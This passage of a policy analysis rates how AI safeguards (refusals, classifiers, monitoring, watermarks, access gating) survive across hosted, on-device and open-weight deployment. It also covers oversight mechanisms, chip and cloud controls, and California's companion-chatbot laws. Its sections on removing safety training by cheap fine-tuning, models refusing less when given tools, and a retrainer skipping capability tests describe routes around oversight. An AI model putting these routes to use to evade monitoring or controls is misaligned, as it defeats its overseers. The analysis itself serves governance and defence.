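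The table rates how well six safeguards work against a person who wants to get around them. A safeguard survives if it works about as well as it does in hosted chat. It weakens if it only partly works or depends on someone other than the developer. It fails if the person can leave it out or if nobody can apply it. Access gating means identity checks, vetted access and bans.

| Safeguard | Hosted agents | Locked devices | Open weights at a third-party host | Open weights run alone |
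|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access gating | Weakens: an account may not show who gives the instructions | Weakens: the maker can remove an app but rarely sees misuse | Weakens: a rejected customer can try another host | Fails: anyone with the hardware can run a copy |
| Withdrawal | Survives: the host can switch the model off | Weakens: each device has to receive the update | Weakens: one host can stop while others continue | Fails: nobody can recall the copies |
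| Classifiers | Weakens: steps that look harmless can add up to harm | Survives: the owner can't normally remove them | Weakens: the host has to choose to add them | Fails: the owner can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Survives: tool calls leave detailed records | Fails: requests don't reach the maker | Weakens: each host sees only its own customers | Fails: no company sees the traffic |
| Refusals | Weakens: many models refuse less when they have tools | Survives: the owner can't normally retrain the model | Weakens: a host can offer a retrained version | Fails: the owner can train them away |
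| Watermarks | Weakens: code and actions carry little of the mark | Weakens: the device would have to hold the key | Weakens: customers can choose a host that adds none | Fails: the owner's software picks the words |

The last column looks bleak because it covers cases where someone is trying to remove the controls. Refusals still work for people who don't want to remove them, and few people own the hardware to run the largest models on their own.

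### Where the prediction was too simple

With the move to agents, developers lost the safeguard of a person reading the model's output, as expected, but two other controls also weakened. Refusals became less reliable, because many models that decline a request in chat will carry it out with tools. Accounts became worse evidence of who was giving the instructions, because attackers stole API keys and companies connected their own software to the models.

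Agents helped monitoring in one way, however, because a tool call records what the agent did and to whom. Ansari adds that Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign parts of this record. When a customer's software passes Claude's earlier reasoning back to the model, Anthropic can check that Claude produced it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing. Outsiders can't use these signatures to check where a record came from.

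A third-party host acquires the developer's powers over the host's own customers, and it can be stricter than the developer. Ansari gives the example of Google, which runs its own filter for child sexual abuse images on pictures that customers send to Claude through Google's cloud, in addition to Anthropic's filtering. The prediction did not account for commercial competition, in which a careful host of an open-weight model may lose business to a careless one.

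Locked devices kept more safety controls than the predicted refusals and filters, because Apple also decides which apps people can install. But an app can include its own model, so the lock protects the built-in model better than it protects the phone's owner from other models.

The prediction also assumed that a company running a model could read what passed through it. WhatsApp's Private Processing is an exception, because sealed hardware keeps Meta from reading the requests. In May 2026, none of the four large providers that Ansari studied offered sealed hardware through its ordinary model interface, although Google and Amazon had the technology in their clouds. If the providers start to offer it, a hosted model could become as hard to monitor as one on a phone, though the host could still switch it off.

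### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

The five conditions help explain why a safeguard stops working, but not whether anyone has built it well enough to rely on. Ansari tried to assess this in September 2026 for controls that apply while people use a model, rather than during training.

Ansari started with 27 candidate mechanisms. Each needed an academic source that described how it would work and provider documentation that showed either a product or a significant gap. It also had to differ from the others in practice. After mergers and rejections, 20 remained: six for monitoring use, seven for verifying claims about use, and seven for restricting use. Ansari rated each one's readiness from the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and chose the more cautious rating when in doubt.

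Ansari gave fifteen mechanisms the top rating because a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. They include usage records, account identification, output filters, rate limits, restrictions on agents' tools and the power to suspend a customer. Two others, including sealed hardware that proves which model it is running, could follow within two or three years. Another two, including mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari considered only one mechanism speculative, the use of energy measurements for each request for oversight.

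A mechanism can be on sale and still fail against a capable opponent, so the figure of fifteen is easy to misread. Ansari therefore scored all twenty mechanisms against opponents in four roles (the developer, the company running the model, the user and the person retraining it), each at three levels of resources. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a state-level user. None was adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines.

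Fine-tuning, which means retraining a finished model on new examples, creates a different problem. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten examples compromised a model's safety training, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own retraining service. Ansari explains that such retraining can remove any control that depends on the weights, above all refusals, but can't by itself change the software around the model. Limits on an agent's tools therefore continue to apply unless whoever retrains the model also controls that software. Separate filters, rate limits and account suspensions also persist unless that person controls the host's platform.

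This is why retraining does less damage on a developer's servers than on a home computer. It may remove the model's refusals in both places, but at home one person controls the weights, the software and the machine. Ansari's scores don't fully show this difference because Ansari scored each mechanism as a whole and gave no credit for the parts that survive. Ansari rates filters as inadequate against a moderately capable person who retrains the model, and sandboxes and off-switches as inadequate against a highly capable one, even though Anthropic could still switch off a retrained Claude on its own servers. Ansari acknowledges that counting the surviving parts would raise the scores.

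Ansari rated published capability tests as adequate against retraining at every level, reasoning that a test would reveal the changed model. But whoever retrained the model could skip the test or submit a different model, and Ansari marks this rating for reconsideration.

The ratings come mainly from one person. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari reports this as a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The unweighted kappa is 0.53, and changing a single rating would move the weighted one by about 0.13. Nobody rechecked the scores for performance against opponents. Ansari also searched the companies' documents for keywords without reading them in full, and did not rate models that people run themselves. The taxonomy is therefore a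 good guide to what large hosts could do now, but a weaker guide to how well those measures would work.

### Controls outside the model

Where the safeguards around a model fail, other controls may still apply to something else its user needs, such as processors or laboratory materials.

Cloud companies rent out the processors that large models run on, and they can set rules for every model on their machines, whoever developed it. Ansari compared four settings: national regulation, international agreements, industry self-regulation and cloud platforms. Platforms could use ten of the twenty mechanisms as main tools, more than any other setting, while self-regulation could use only one. Ansari considers banking the closest precedent, because institutions in more than 200 jurisdictions check their customers and report suspicious payments. But monitoring individual AI requests would reduce privacy,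 and Ansari considers it legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. Cloud rules also don't apply to anyone who owns enough hardware to run a large model without renting.

Chip makers could reach some of those owners. Gomes proposes processors that can prove what they are running, with limits on large jobs that don't supply this proof. Processors already in use lack these features. Whoever sets the limits would also gain power over private computing, which Gomes recognises as a civil liberties problem. The control would reach fewer models over time, because as small machines become able to run more capable models, fewer kinds of misuse need large machines. Gomes reports that the cost of running a system about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

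DNA-synthesis screening applies to biological weapons and works the same way whether the advice came from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. They can't stop someone who makes the DNA without them or obtains a pathogen elsewhere, and buyers can avoid screening if even one company doesn't do it. Screening costs the companies money, because experts have to examine the false alarms, and it delays some legitimate research.

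Software patching also works regardless of which model could find a flaw, because the flaw is gone once a maintainer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Restricting access to Mythos was meant to give defenders time to do this. Most of the work falls on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and on organisations that have to test and install each update. Old equipment that nobody updates remains exposed, and patches do nothing against fraud or propaganda.

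Liability for use covers the widest range of harms, because a court can consider what someone did with a model however they obtained it. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can apply to a company that deploys a modified model, which gives businesses a reason to retest a model after changing it. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and requires a defendant who can be found. Gomes accepts that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. Liability also makes careful companies pay for insurance and legal advice, and may discourage small ones from offering useful products.

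A developer's contract terms are a poor substitute, because a use policy linked from a download page may not bind the person who downloads the model. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

Cloud and chip controls address many kinds of harm, but they work only while capable models need large machines. Screening and patching each address only one kind, but changes in how models are deployed don't weaken them, so governments have a reason to invest in both even while most people still use hosted models.

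### Laws that name a technology

The three older laws had different outcomes. The American government relaxed its encryption controls, copying shifted to methods the digital audio law didn't cover, and the FCC extended the wiretap law to part of the internet.

Their wording explains only part of this. The audio law defined its devices narrowly, while the wiretap law described a function and gave an agency the power to apply it. But the encryption rules also defined their subject largely by function, and the government still gave way once the controls became too costly to keep. Even the extended wiretap law couldn't make a company hand over conversations it couldn't read. A broad definition can keep a new product within a law, but someone still has to be able to do what the law requires.

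Legal scholars have long debated technology-neutral law, which avoids naming particular technologies. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Bert-Jaap Koops distinguished several aims of neutrality, including treating conduct alike online and offline, not favouring one technology over another, and writing laws that last. Koops treated neutrality as a starting point, because general wording lasts longer but can leave people unsure what the law requires. Chris Reed was more sceptical in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), arguing that lawmakers had adopted the idea without examining what it meant or whether it would work.

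In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses described four problems that new technology causes: conduct that no law addresses, doubt about how an existing law applies, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that have lost their purpose. Neutral wording helps when a rule covers too little, but it can make the opposite problem worse, because a broad definition may cover products nobody had in mind.

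Paul Ohm defended specific wording in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). When a surveillance law names a technology, the power it grants weakens as people switch to other technologies, and the police have to ask the legislature for a new power. Neutral wording lets the power grow without a new legislative debate. Senator Leahy objected to the broadband ruling on similar grounds.

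Ohm's argument matters for AI because usage monitoring is both a safeguard and a form of surveillance. A law could broadly define the harm a company must prevent, but narrowly specify whose conversations the company may read and how long it may keep them. The duty to prevent harm would then already apply to the company's next product, but lawmakers would have to revisit the law before the monitoring could be extended.

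Some current AI rules also depend on a model's form, though less obviously. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari objects that a developer can also make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, which doesn't count towards the total. Gomes adds that under EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as its provider only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes far too little computation to qualify. A count of operations is easier to check than a judgement about danger, so it works as a first filter, but it doesn't measure what people can do with the model.

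### California's companion chatbot law

SB 243, a California law in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them mainly by function, as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like replies in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Moving a chatbot from a website to a phone therefore doesn't exempt it from the definition.

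One exclusion in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* does name a device. It covers a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant, but only if the device neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A smart speaker could therefore lose the exclusion through a software update that made it do either. The exclusions in the 1992 audio law had no comparable condition.

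The device still matters in some cases. Suppose a company offers the same emotionally neutral assistant on a stand-alone speaker and on a phone. The speaker version qualifies for the exclusion. The phone version doesn't, so the company would have to show that the assistant falls outside the main definition or within another exclusion, such as the one for bots used only for customer service. The phone version will often be exempt too, but that is less certain.

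California's 2025 law requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Operators must also tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill SB 1119, which changes these duties. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

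According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new law keeps the definition, the suicide procedure and a general duty to tell users who might be misled that the chatbot isn't human. It replaces the older duties towards known minors with a longer list, most of which applies from 1 July 2027. The section that deletes the older duties sets no later date. If it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as California laws usually do, minors could lose the older protections six months before the main replacements apply.

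By default, the new rules limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator can connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

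The five conditions show which of these duties would still work away from hosted chat:

- **Crisis referral** needs software that reads the message as it passes. A phone can do that without a server.
- **The daily limit** covers all of an operator's companion chatbots together, so an operator with several products needs an account or some other link between them.
- **Record-keeping** requires an operator to preserve relevant conversations for at least three years after a serious case. An operator that stores nothing, or can't read what it stores, may have nothing to preserve.
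- **Risk assessment** comes before each new or substantially changed version. It can't cover changes that a user makes after downloading the weights.

California requires protections for children without making every operator identify its users. An operator can get a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store, which suits a model running entirely on a phone. An operator that doesn't determine ages has to give everyone the children's protections. The June order gave Anthropic no similar alternative to a complete shutdown.

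SB 1119 places its duties on whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. A company that builds a companion app on Kimi K3 therefore has the same duties as OpenAI. If someone downloads the weights and builds a companion for private use, there may be no operator, because a file of weights has no interface and isn't yet a chatbot. If a company publishes a complete companion program for home computers, the state can sue that company, but a user who controls the computer can still remove the time limits.

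The broad definition can also cover too much. Before SB 243 became law, Crowell & Moring warned in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) that the bill might reach beyond chatbots aimed at children. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a customer's repeated contacts with a chatbot could count as a sustained relationship, and expects the most uncertainty over general-purpose products. People confide in general assistants too, so a definition limited to products sold as companions would have missed some of the conversations that worried lawmakers. The broader wording leaves companies to work out whether a homework assistant also counts as a companion.

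The time limits depend more on chat. They count how long a child spends in a session or in conversation, so an agent that shops overnight for a child may use none of the two hours. The operator's risk assessment would still have to consider any foreseeable financial harm.
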